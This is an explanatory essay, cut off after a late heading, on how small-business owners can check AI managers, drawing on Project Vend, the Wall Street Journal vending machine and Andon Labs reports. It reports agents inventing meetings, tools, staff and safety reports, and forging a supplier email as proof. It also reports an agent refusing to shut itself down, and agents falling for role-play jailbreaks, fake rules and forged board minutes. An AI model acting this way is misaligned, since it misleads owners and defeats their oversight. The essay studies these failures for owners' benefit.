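# Small business owners and the AI managers they cannot audit

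## Why a small business owner cannot easily check an AI manager

An AI manager is an AI system that makes and carries out business decisions over days or weeks with little human direction. It may order stock, set prices, answer customers or draw up the staff rota. The technology grew out of chatbots. A language model that drafts emails on request can also send them, read the replies and place orders once someone connects it to an inbox and a payment card. Since 2025 a few companies have let such systems run vending machines, shops and a café, partly to learn what goes wrong. Those companies employ engineers who can inspect how the systems work, but the owner of an ordinary small business usually can't do this herself, and she pays for the system's mistakes.

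The owner of a hypothetical pet-supply shop with three part-time staff gives an AI manager a debit card, the shop's inbox and control of its prices, then goes back to serving customers. On Friday she reviews the information she has. Her bank balance is $1,900 lower than last week. Two customers have complained to her in person, one about a late parcel and one about a rude reply. In its short weekly summary, the AI manager reports that sales were steady, that it got a better price on cat litter and that it dealt with all complaints.

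The owner does not see the forty emails behind the cat litter deal, the minimum order in it that will fill her stockroom until spring, or the customer who argued his way to 30% off and told a friend how. The dog food was priced wrong from Tuesday night to Thursday morning, and the people who noticed either bought it gladly or went elsewhere without saying anything. Any of these, or the insurance bill, might explain the $1,900.

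### How an AI manager works

At the centre is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own it does nothing between requests. Ordinary software around it calls the model again and again, and one turn of that loop goes roughly like this:

1. The software assembles a text. It contains the system prompt (the model's standing instructions, such as "keep margins above 20%"), the AI manager's saved notes, and the latest events, say a new email from a supplier.
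2. The model produces a reply, which can include a request to use a tool. A tool is any function the software offers: send an email, change a price, pay an invoice.
3. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

The model's context window limits how much text it can take into account at once. Weeks of emails may exceed that limit, in which case the software drops older material or replaces it with a summary, and the model has to rely on the notes for the missing details. If a note is false, the model will build on it as fact in later turns.

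Something similar happened in 2026 with Vendo, an AI agent from Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI models in charge of real businesses. About 25 journalists at *Fortune* had Vendo buy supplies for a conference. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before the event, barely in time. Anyone relying on Vendo's notes would have thought the shopping was finished. A card statement with no matching charge would have revealed the problem, because it is an independent record that the AI manager cannot write or edit.

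Andon Labs runs its shops and cafés with several agents. A lead agent oversees sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. This gives the owner much more text to check, and a mistake by one agent can show up in another's work.

An AI manager's work can leave an activity log, a step-by-step record of its messages and actions. In principle, the log makes an AI manager easier to check than a person, whose reasoning mostly leaves no written record, but in practice it is too long for the owner to read. Suppose the loop runs 120 times a day and adds 300 words each time. In a seven-day week, the log grows by 252,000 words, which would take about 17 hours to read, not counting time spent checking invoices. Asking the AI manager why it did something is quicker but less reliable, because the model generates a new answer from whatever is in its context window at that moment, and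 that answer may not match what led to the action.

### Misaligned and exploited behaviour

Misaligned behaviour is conduct by the AI manager that the owner did not want and would reject if she saw it. The term does not require bad intent, so Vendo's false notes count as misaligned behaviour. Exploited behaviour is harmful conduct that a customer, supplier or other outsider has induced.

The *Fortune* journalists tried hard to induce faults. They asked Vendo for firearms and edible insects. One editor used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to forge a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior colleagues and told Vendo to treat the request as official. Vendo refused every request. If it had accepted the letter, the result would have looked much the same on a bank statement as a purchase made by mistake, but the remedy would have been different. To guard against forged letters, an owner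 needs limits on what outsiders can obtain by asking, whereas she can only catch false notes if she has something to compare them with.

Exploited behaviour is not always easy to separate from other failures. The journalists' many requests also led to the false notes, although nobody seems to have been trying to get false notes specifically. The distinction still affects how an owner finds out about a problem, because exploited behaviour usually benefits someone outside the business, such as the customer who got the 30% discount, and that person has every reason to keep quiet.

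### How many small businesses have handed over decisions

Few small businesses have AI managers so far, though the headline figures for AI use are high. *How small businesses are really using AI around the country* (Scribner, 2026) reports that 86% of 2,474 owners from a Goldman Sachs small-business programme use AI at work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026) reports that 66% of American small businesses use AI.

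Official figures are far lower. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) averaged results from the Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey up to early October 2026 and got 23.3% for firms with one to four employees and 40.7% for firms with 250 or more. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found 28% among businesses with up to nine employees in June 2026, against 49% among the largest.

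Much of the gap comes from differences in whom the surveyors ask and what they count. Graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme are not typical small business owners, and the Census Bureau asks only about the past two weeks. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", but it now asks about use in "any business function" (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The broader question includes simple tasks such as drafting emails.

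None of these figures distinguishes an owner who uses AI for help with a newsletter from one who has handed over purchasing to it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with about 117,000 responses from American firms of all sizes between November 2025 and February 2026. Workers use generative AI most for writing and editing, at 85%, followed by searching for information, at 50%. Sourcing, which would include purchases by an AI manager with a payment card, is among the business functions where AI is used least. Two-thirds of the firms using AI use it only to support tasks, not to replace them or create new ones.

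The best available figure for how many small firms use AI agents is low and uncertain. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) reports an OECD survey of 2,018 small and medium-sized firms. Of the 1,240 that use AI, 3.6% deploy agents, mainly for multi-step work such as bookings, invoices and marketing campaigns. That is about 45 firms, or 2% of everyone surveyed. Two-thirds of the respondents were in Japan, and all of them were recruited through digital platforms, so they are probably keener on software than the average small firm. The paper also gives 3.6% as the share of firms that both use advanced tools and use AI across most of the business, which is a narrower group.

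The survey closed in early 2026, and the share may well have risen since. *Small Business Owners Are Replacing Entire Teams With AI* (Hill, 2026) describes founders who manage whole teams of AI agents across all their operations. The survey suggests that such owners are a small minority, and that most small firms that "use AI" still have a person read the draft before it goes out.

### Hidden action and hidden information

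Owners had trouble checking their managers long before software. Economists call it the principal-agent problem. A principal, here the owner, relies on an agent who acts on her behalf, whose conduct she cannot fully observe and whose aims may differ from hers. ("Agent" in this sense covers a human shop manager as much as an AI one.)

Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) divides the cost of having an agent act for a principal into three parts. The principal spends money on monitoring, and the agent spends money on bonding, or guarantees of good conduct. The third part is the residual loss, the harm from decisions that still differ from what the principal would have wanted. A human manager can offer references, a deposit or a reputation in a small town as a bond. An AI manager has nothing of its own to pledge, although its vendor might offer a guarantee. The owner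 therefore has to rely more on monitoring, which has a large fixed cost. An expert needs about as long to understand one AI manager's set-up in a shop with $300,000 in sales as in a chain with $30 million.

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability*, from 1979, gives the mathematics of hidden action. The outcome x, say the week's profit, depends on the agent's action a and on chance θ:

x = x(a, θ)

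The principal, here the owner, sees the outcome, x, but not the agent's action, a, or the chance conditions, θ, that also affect it. A bad week may be due to poorly set prices or to rain, and in a good week luck can hide a poor decision. Holmström found that a second signal, y, is valuable whenever it carries information about the action that x does not already contain, even if y is noisy. In his model the principal uses the signal to set the agent's pay. An owner cannot usefully do that with software, but can still use the signal to help work out what happened.

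For the pet shop, x is the bank balance. A supplier's invoice is a good y because it lists the quantity and unit price, and the supplier wrote it. The AI manager's summary may well be accurate, but it is a weaker y because the AI being checked chose what to include.

Hidden information is a separate difficulty. The owner may see what the agent did and still be unable to judge it, because the agent had facts that she lacks. For example, she can see that the AI manager switched suppliers, but she can't tell whether that was sensible without the three rival quotes and the email warning of delays. A human manager would have such facts in his head, whereas an AI manager's are probably in the activity log, in plain English, somewhere among the 252,000 words. The log's length makes them hard to find, so an owner who can pay someone to search it is better off than she would be with a human manager,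 but an owner who can't is in much the same position.

### Why spot checks do not deter software

Employers who can't watch everything often check at random and punish what they find. The logic fits in one line, which goes back to Gary Becker's work on the economics of crime in the 1960s. Let G be the gain from cheating, p the chance of a check and F the penalty if the check finds something. A self-interested employee stays honest when

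p × F ≥ G

Suppose a shift manager could pocket $200 a week, and losing the job would cost him $10,000. The owner can deter him with a p of only 2%, which means checking one random week in fifty. If each check has only a one-in-four chance of catching the theft, p has to rise to 8%, or about one week in twelve. Even then, the owner rarely has to check, because the fear of a check is usually enough to deter the manager.

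With an AI manager, both sides of the inequality fail. There is no penalty F, because the software draws no wage and has no career to lose. The owner can cancel the subscription to protect herself from further mistakes, but the threat of cancellation doesn't discourage the software from making them. Often there is no gain G either. Vendo gained nothing by recording unbought items as bought, so there was no gain for a penalty to outweigh.

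The threat of shutdown seems a poor choice for the owner's penalty F, although some models do act as if being switched off mattered. When a *Fortune* staff member asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, Vendo refused. Lichtenberg reports that Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' co-founder, raised the idea of a self-preservation instinct with a smile. But Vendo may have been right to ignore a drastic order from someone with no authority to give it. An owner also cannot tell how strongly a threat in the system prompt affects the model, so she cannot use it to choose p. A penalty might reach the vendor, through lost business or a lawsuit, and give it reason to build a better product, but it would not change how the current product behaves.

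So a check on software has to earn its keep by finding faults. Suppose a fault costs L dollars a day, the owner checks every T days, and each check finds the fault with probability q. On average the fault runs for half an interval before the first check, and every failed check adds a whole interval. The expected cost is

L × T × (1/q − 1/2)

A pricing error that loses $40 a day costs $420 on average if the owner checks weekly and each check has a 50% chance of catching it. With checks of the same quality, the average loss rises to $1,800 if the owner checks monthly, and to over $20,000 if the owner checks one week in fifty, which was plenty for the shift manager. Weekly checks of a better record, one that exposes the error nine times in ten, reduce the average loss to about $170.

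The owner can also control L directly with a hard limit, which is a restriction that a bank, payment service or software permission enforces even if the AI manager ignores its instructions. If the bank caps card spending at $50 a day, daily card losses cannot exceed that amount, however bad the checks are. The cap does not limit losses from selling dog food below cost, because those losses don't go through the card.

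### What large firms have, and how human fraud comes to light

Large firms spread oversight across several people. They separate duties, so the employee who orders goods does not also receive them or pay the invoice, and a false order needs at least two people to go along with it. They also employ internal auditors, who answer to someone other than the manager under review, and technical staff, who can restrict a system's permissions or search its logs. The pet shop's owner removed the separation of duties in an afternoon by giving one AI manager control of the card, the inbox and the prices.

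The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, has measured how wide this gap is. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of fraud by employees, managers and owners that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The victim organisations had these controls in place at the time:

| Control | 100 or more employees | Fewer than 100 |
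|---|---|---|
| Internal audit department | 92% | 38% |
| External audit of accounts | 91% | 51% |
| Hotline for reports | 85% | 24% |
| Management review | 79% | 41% |
| Proactive data monitoring | 58% | 17% |
| Surprise audits | 52% | 16% |

The right-hand column almost certainly overstates the checks an ordinary small business has in place. A firm with 90 employees counts as small here, and a corner shop rarely brings in a certified fraud examiner, let alone runs an internal audit department. On the technical side, Bianchini and colleagues found that only 13% of their firms regularly review staff access to information systems, and 7% have an outside expert assess their security each year. Money is part of the reason, since Scribner reports that 73% of owners in the Goldman Sachs survey spend $100 a month or less on AI, which would buy very little of a specialist's time.

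In firms with fewer than 100 employees, the median loss to fraud by human staff was $126,000, the highest of any size group, though only slightly above the $123,000 at firms with 10,000 or more. Across firms of all sizes, the typical fraud lasted twelve months before anyone found it. Frauds by managers had a median loss of $125,000 and lasted fourteen months, compared with $50,000 and eight months for frauds by ordinary employees. These were deliberate thefts, and an AI manager does not steal for itself, so the dollar figures do not predict what an owner would lose by using one. The durations are better evidence of how long a trusted manager's conduct can go unnoticed by an owner.

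Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit did. Employees gave 55% of those tips, so staff tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds. When an AI manager has taken over the purchasing and correspondence, few employees are in a position to notice anything wrong. Customers and suppliers, who gave 21% and 11% of the tips, can still write in, but in the pet shop the AI manager would read their messages first.

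Account reconciliation, which means matching the books against bank statements and similar records, uncovered only 5% of the frauds. Those frauds were found after a median of eight months, compared with twelve for frauds uncovered by tips. Firms that reconcile carefully may differ in other ways, so reconciliation may not fully explain the faster detection. But it doesn't require anyone to read activity logs, and many owners already pay someone who can do it. According to Enterprise Nation's *One in five small businesses regularly use AI*, 64% of British small businesses turn to their accountant for advice on technology. Most accountants could spot a supplier's invoice for goods the business has no use for, even though few could judge whether a system prompt is any good.

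## Project Vend: AI-run vending machines at Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let an AI manager run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a little fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Its customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom tried to trick the AI. The companies called this Project Vend and continued it in a more elaborate form for the rest of the year. Little money was at stake and the people watching knew how the system worked, so they were able to see its mistakes in unusual detail. An ordinary owner could have found some of these mistakes from a till total or a supplier's invoice, but would probably never have heard about others.

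### The first shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an AI manager nicknamed Claudius, a version of the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to its system prompt, Claudius owned a vending machine, had to make profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The prompt also included practical details, such as how many items fit in a slot and that people at Andon Labs would do physical work for an hourly fee.

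Claudius could search the web, change the prices at the checkout and chat with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging app. It kept notes on things like its cash balance, because the shop's full history would not have fitted in its context window. Its email tool for writing to wholesalers couldn't send real email. Instead, staff from Andon Labs, who also restocked the fridge, received the messages and played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Lewis-Kraus remarks in *What Is Claude?*, a 2026 *New Yorker* article, that there turned out to be good reason for this precaution. A pet-shop owner who connects an AI manager to her real inbox has nobody between it and her suppliers.

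The shop lost money, most steeply on tungsten cubes. An employee had asked for a cube of the very dense metal, and soon many others wanted one. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then bought a large batch to sell below cost. Lewis-Kraus reports that Claudius's net worth fell by 17% in one day in April.

Claudius also gave discounts to almost anyone who argued for one. It handed out discount codes on Slack, let other customers use them to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. Employees made up their own codes, according to Lewis-Kraus, and one of them got 100% off. Claudius also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers. Giving everybody a discount that large can turn an ordinary retail margin into a loss. For example, a snack that costs the shop $2.00 and is priced at $2.50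 would sell for $1.88. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, replying that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. For a time it also told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up on Venmo, a payment app.

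Customers noticed several of these faults because they could see the prices and the conversations. An owner without access to Slack would probably have caught only some of them. She could have found the cube losses by comparing the supplier's invoice with the till, product by product, though a weekly total would have shown only that money was short. A stock count might have exposed the invented Venmo account, since goods would have left the fridge with no matching payment. But the accounts would not have shown the missed $85 profit on the Irn-Bru, because the sale never happened. The only record of it was in a chat message, and the customer had no particular reason to report it.

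### The man in the blue blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius mentioned a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. Nobody named Sarah worked there. When an Andon employee said so, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also said it had phoned Andon's main office to complain. Axel Backlund, Andon's other co-founder, replied that Andon had no main office, so Claudius had imagined the call. Claudius then claimed to have signed its contract with Andon in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*.

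The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. Claudius's notes later described a fictitious meeting with that team, in which it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the puzzled employees and went back to selling snacks.

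Anthropic does not know what caused the episode. Petersson gave a partial account in The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, an August 2025 podcast interview. Claudius had been complaining about Backlund's short, informal messages, and the idea that it was a person began in that exchange and spread to its simultaneous conversations with customers. Petersson said the episode lasted more than 36 hours and ended abruptly once the imaginary meeting was in the notes.

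An owner would probably have heard about the blazer from customers. The meeting is more worrying, because an owner who checked the AI manager's notes afterwards would have found what looked like a record of a conversation with named colleagues and a sensible reason for the odd behaviour. To refute it, she would have had to ask the people who were supposedly there.

### New models, better records and a checklist

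Anthropic published a second *Project Vend* report in December 2025. By then the business had machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed most of the system. They replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. They did not train either new model to run a shop, and they added no special defences against manipulation.

Claudius got customer-management software to track customers, suppliers and orders. Its stock system now always displayed what it had paid for each item, which addressed the cause of the cube losses. It could also browse suppliers' websites and send payment links to collect a customer's money before placing an order. It still could not pay for anything itself, so it had to ask a person before every purchase.

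The companies also required Claudius to research the cost and delivery time of any new product a customer requested before giving a quote. Prices went up and promised waits got longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic counts this procedure among the most effective changes it made and compares it to the checklists that help human employees avoid familiar mistakes.

The project also added two AI agents. One, Clothius, took over custom T-shirts, hats and similar items so that Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. Clothius made a decent profit on many of its products, and even found a way to make money on some kinds of tungsten cube, helped by a laser etching machine that Andon Labs bought. The other, Seymour Cash, managed Claudius as its "chief executive."

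Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as phase two went on. This was an improvement, but the figure combines all the machines, so profits at a good location could hide losses at a bad one. Anthropic also acknowledged that the shop still could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. How much each change contributed is hard to tell, because the companies kept altering the system and left no machine on the old set-up for comparison. The cost display and the pricing procedure are the most likely causes of the improvement, because Claudius had been quoting prices without knowing its costs and these changes showed it the costs.

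This is encouraging for a small business, since neither change requires an expert to read the AI manager's reasoning. The pet shop's owner could ask her software supplier whether the system shows the purchase price whenever it sets a selling price, then check the answer herself with a few invoices.

### Seymour Cash and the trouble with AI supervisors

Seymour Cash set targets for Claudius, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius reported back on a private Slack channel. After Seymour became Claudius's boss, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Seymour also turned down more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently.

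Yet the chief executive approved such requests about eight times as often as it denied them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The drop in discounts could easily mislead an owner, because a refund gives up the whole price of an item and a discount usually gives up only part of it. Suppose a shop sells $10 items and in one week grants ten 25% discounts and two full refunds, which cost it $45. If discounts then fall by 80% and refunds triple, it grants two discounts and six refunds, which cost it $65. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money despite its chief executive.

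Seymour's reports weren't always accurate. One message to Claudius, which also set rules for financial discipline, gave a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20, and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The correct gap is $12,350.80. The error is small, and anyone with a calculator could have found it.

On some mornings the staff found that the two agents had been chatting all night, drifting from sales figures to "eternal transcendence". Each message costs money to generate, so an owner might first have learned of the problem from her software bill. More forceful prompts eventually stopped the chats.

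Seymour may have been so lenient because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius. Anthropic says the two agents shared many of the same blind spots. Backlund described a typical disagreement in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview from June 2026. Seymour would insist on the margin, Claudius would answer that this customer was in a difficult situation and deserved a discount, and Seymour would agree to make an exception. After some more discussion, they would hold the same view. Petersson hypothesizes that a prompt demanding ruthless capitalism only temporarily masked the models' training as helpful assistants, and that both agents slid back towards their trained habits as their own messages filled the context window.

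Some simple probability shows how much this matters. The chance that a bad request gets past both agents is

P(both accept) = P(manager accepts) × P(supervisor accepts, given that the manager has accepted)

An owner shouldn't assume that two agents are twice as safe as one. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the manager accepts 20% of bad requests. If the supervisor also accepts 20%, and its mistakes are independent of the manager's, only 4% get through. But the supervisor receives only requests that have already persuaded a copy of the same model, and the manager may well argue for them. If the supervisor accepts 80% of those, 16% get through, and it has blocked only a fifth of the bad requests that reached it.

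Both agents missed the same problems with the onion contract. An engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour called the idea brilliant and proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides settling the difference from the market price later. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law, the Onion Futures Act, bans this kind of deal, and Seymour cancelled it. The agents also hadn't objected to a business run from an office fridge speculating on onion prices. A pet-shop owner would be unlikely to know the law, but she could probably see that a shop like hers shouldn't make such a deal, if someone showed her the contract before it took effect.

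One supervisor's failure does not prove that AI supervision is useless. Backlund thought there were many ways to improve the arrangement. A supervisor that used a different model, or was given only the costs and the proposed price, might have been harder to persuade. Some of the job needs no AI, because checkout software can block any price below cost, whatever a customer says.

### Did the customers just get bored?

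There is another explanation for part of the improvement. The number of discounts a shop gives depends on two things:

discounts = requests × share of requests granted

An 80% fall could mean that Claudius and Seymour had become much stricter, or that employees had stopped asking. Anthropic says better prompts helped, but also that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals and had moved on to other tricks. Without a count of the requests, readers can't tell how much each contributed to the fall.

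The other tricks included attempts to buy gold bars below the market price. When an employee reported that people were taking food without paying, Claudius tried to hire him as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A colleague had to tell it that it had no authority to employ anyone. Eventually the tricks slowed down as well, because an AI-run shop in the office had come to seem normal. A shopkeeper would have the same problem, because she could not tell from a good month's accounts whether her AI manager had resisted manipulation or had not met anyone who tried it. Anthropic dealt with this problem by finding new customers, and offered a machine to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*.

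### How the journalists got everything for free

The machine arrived in late 2025. Joanna Stern of the *Journal* looked after it for three weeks and wrote about the result in an article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The machine was a cabinet, a fridge and a touch screen, with no sensors or locks. Stern took in deliveries, stocked the shelves, logged the inventory and added a security camera. Customers paid on the honor system. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that the AI started with $1,000 and could make individual purchases of up to $80.

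Anthropic wanted the journalists to try both generations of the system, so they used the old set-up, with Sonnet 3.7, for the first week. Claudius kept to its rules while only a few of Stern's colleagues were in the Slack channel. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. It eventually declared an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All" and made everything free, which was supposed to last one day.

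Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was breaking a *Journal* rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and had to stop charging. The rule was fake, but Claudius set every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and several bottles of wine, all of which arrived and were given to the staff for free. Claudius also told one of Stern's colleagues that it had left cash for her beside the machine, and Stern found her there looking for the money.

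By then Claudius had lost more than $1,000. The final loss was presumably smaller because the newspaper returned the PlayStation, which may be why Slashdot's headline mentions hundreds of dollars. A PlayStation 5 costs several hundred dollars, so either a person approved the purchase or nothing enforced the $80 limit. An owner who relies on such a limit should test it with a purchase it should block.

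After a week the newsroom got the newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special requests. Long then showed Claudius a forged PDF describing the business as a public-benefit corporation registered in Delaware, whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees. She also forged minutes of a board meeting, naming people in the Slack channel as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's approval power and temporarily halted all for-profit sales.

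Claudius told Seymour about the forged board decision. The two agents discussed it at length, Seymour accepted it, and everything became free again. An additional reason Seymour failed this time was that it relied on the word of Claudius, which had just believed the forgery, and had no way to check a company register or call a real director.

Nobody needed an audit to notice any of this. The touch screen showed the zero prices, the journalists were celebrating on Slack, and Stern could read the agents' private channel. The pet shop's owner would also have found out, though more slowly, because the till keeps an independent record and would have shown no takings for the day even though the shelves were empty. If the journalists had wanted to profit without being noticed, they might have asked for 30% off instead, and the takings would have looked like those of a slow week.

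Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius's context window had filled up with conversations and instructions, making it easier to lose track of its goals. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous behaviour, told Stern that the model in the experiment had fewer safeguards than the version the public uses. So an ordinary customer-service product might have held out longer. But the improved system, Sonnet 4.5 with a supervisor, gave way within two weeks.

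### False authority and the wish to please

Claudius had almost no way to check who was entitled to give it orders. A system prompt, a customer's joke and a forged board resolution all reach a language model as text. A human shop manager who receives surprising board minutes can call the owner, or may already know that there is no board. Claudius could judge only whether a document seemed plausible, and Long had made hers look official.

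The same weakness appeared in the vote on a name for Seymour. One participant told Claudius that all of Apple's employees backed his suggestion and that Tim Cook, the head of Apple, had confirmed this, and Claudius added 164,000 votes. Another participant persuaded Claudius that the vote was to choose the chief executive, not just a name. Claudius announced that an Anthropic employee had won, and he held the post until the next day.

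Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), published in August, covers seven vending machines at AI and technology companies and describes a more ordinary security flaw. The Slack connection showed the agents only a user's name, so some customers created a profile identical to an Andon employee's and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. The sale never went through because a person had to approve each final purchase. Showing the agent a unique account number would have fixed this flaw, but it would not have helped against Barry or Long, who used their own names.

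The AI managers tended to go along with claims they couldn't check. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful caused many of the problems by making them run the business like a friend who wants to be nice. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that Claudius usually resisted a trick of one or two messages but ended up believing any story that someone built up over ten or more. Petersson added that a model asked directly whether an action was illegal would answer correctly, but could still fail to notice when a customer led it into that action step by step. An owner who tests her AI manager with only a few trick questions may therefore trust it too much, because a determined customer can spend much longer trying to deceive it.

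A "Happy Hour" promotion shows how far an AI agent can go to please customers. One of Andon's agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4, devised it to increase sales, offering $50 of store credit for $1. A customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. The agent received no money from him and owed him almost $49,000 in goods. Another customer ordered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent calculated that it had accepted orders that would cost about $493,000 to fill, against revenue of $40.

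The bank account would have given no warning. Its balance still stood at about $1,000 because the agent had not yet bought anything, and the losses were all in promises it had yet to keep. A customer saved the business by asking whether the Happy Hour was financially viable. The agent then wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders. Andon Labs found that such reminders from staff or friendly customers often got its agents to act sensibly again. A small shop can hardly count on customers to argue for higher prices, so the owner would need a list of outstanding orders and credits, and would have to check it before the goods fell due.

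### Invented evidence

None of Andon's agents had made a meaningful profit by August 2025, despite regular help from the staff. Their total sales were just over $14,000. The Andon Labs report also describes what happened when people asked the agents to explain themselves, which is more troubling. The first three cases below come from that report, and Backlund described the last one to The Cognitive Revolution.

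| What the agent invented | How it came to light | What an owner could check |
|---|---|---|
| A software tool that filled an Amazon basket for a person to approve | Backlund questioned it, knowing that it had no such tool | The basket itself |
| A pricing team of four named people | Petersson asked for the names, and the agent's reasoning shows it choosing them | The payroll |
| A monthly safety inspection report, with findings and a link | Petersson asked for a report that did not exist | The inspector |
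| An emailed order confirmation | Andon's staff had challenged it about an order it had never placed | The supplier or the card statement |

The most instructive case is the agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 that made up an Amazon tool. Backlund asked it three times how the tool worked, and each answer was more detailed than the last, eventually including the tool's name and the inputs it accepted. When he threatened to shut the system down, the agent promised to stop using the tool but never admitted that it did not exist. Backlund could tell the tool was imaginary because his company had built the agent. An owner who asked the same questions would have come away more confident, believing she was better informed.

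The agent forged the confirmation by sending itself an email that looked like a supplier's, then forwarded it to Andon Labs as proof. An owner might well mistake a forwarded email written by her AI manager for a supplier's record. A confirmation is independent only if the supplier sends it directly to her, at an address the AI manager can't use.

Andon Labs notes that deception is hard to tell from forgetfulness or a model's ordinary tendency to make things up. It found that nearly all these inventions served to satisfy whoever was asking. Whatever the cause, asking an AI manager for evidence can lead it to invent that evidence, and an owner could then pass a fictitious safety report to her insurer in good faith.

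Andon Labs monitors AI agents professionally, but its monitoring had gaps as well. Its staff read most of the conversations with customers, but not the much larger volume of reasoning, tool use and messages between agents. They used other AI models to check that material for obvious misbehaviour as it happened. To save money, they gave these models only a short stretch of messages at a time, which was often too little to establish whether an agent's statement was true. Occasionally, another model went through the whole history in large chunks. In 2026 Backlund told Latent Space that the team still relied on skimming and occasional AI review, and that it was "probably missing some things".

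The most dependable safeguard was a simpler one, requiring a person to approve purchases and outgoing emails. This stopped the $5 MacBooks and an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which an agent tried to source new language-processing algorithms for a vending machine business. It worked because the bad requests were absurd and the reviewer was paying attention. Smaller errors, such as an order for slightly too much cat litter, would be much harder to catch.

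### What later machines have done

These results come from 2025 models, and newer models have done better. Backlund told Latent Space in June 2026 that the machines were running on the latest Sonnet model and that Claudius no longer quoted such low prices. He said Claudius and Seymour had also divided the work sensibly, with Seymour handling new projects, such as a mystery box, and Claudius handling daily requests. One of the podcast's hosts said the operation was now profitable, which it had not been at the start.

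By then the agents could buy things from Amazon themselves, which caused coordination problems. Seymour once told Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour would buy it, but Claudius had already started the checkout and completed the order before reading the message. If Seymour had also bought the item, the business would have paid twice. An owner could find a duplicate charge like that on her card statement without knowing anything about either agent.

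Petersson went further at a *Fortune* conference the same month, Lichtenberg reports. He said that after six months the machine at Anthropic was doing so well that it had become a bit boring, and that he doubted humans could do much better now. He runs the company that builds these systems, so he has an interest in their success. Around the end of those six months, journalists were also emptying a similar machine in New York, so how well a machine does must depend a good deal on who its customers are.

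The *Fortune* test of Vendo gives some independent support for progress, since Vendo rejected a forged letter of the general kind that had worked at the *Journal*. But the attack was weaker, with one letter from an editor compared with 140 messages from an investigative reporter. Vendo also produced false purchase notes because of a rush of orders, without anyone attacking it. Petersson said that the AI performs better in simpler businesses and that the vending machine remains one of the best cases. Shops and cafés, which involve employees, contractors and city regulators, have been messier.

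## Andon Market: an AI that manages shop staff

Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district on 1 April 2026 and put an AI manager called Luna in charge of it. Claudius had relied on Andon's own people for physical work at the vending machines, but Luna hired strangers, set their hours, watched them on camera and in August recommended dismissing one of them. Mistakes in managing staff are harder to find in the accounts than a tungsten cube sold below cost, because failing to enforce a rule doesn't produce an invoice. However, staff can see what the AI manager gets wrong and tell the owner.

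### A lease, a card and one instruction

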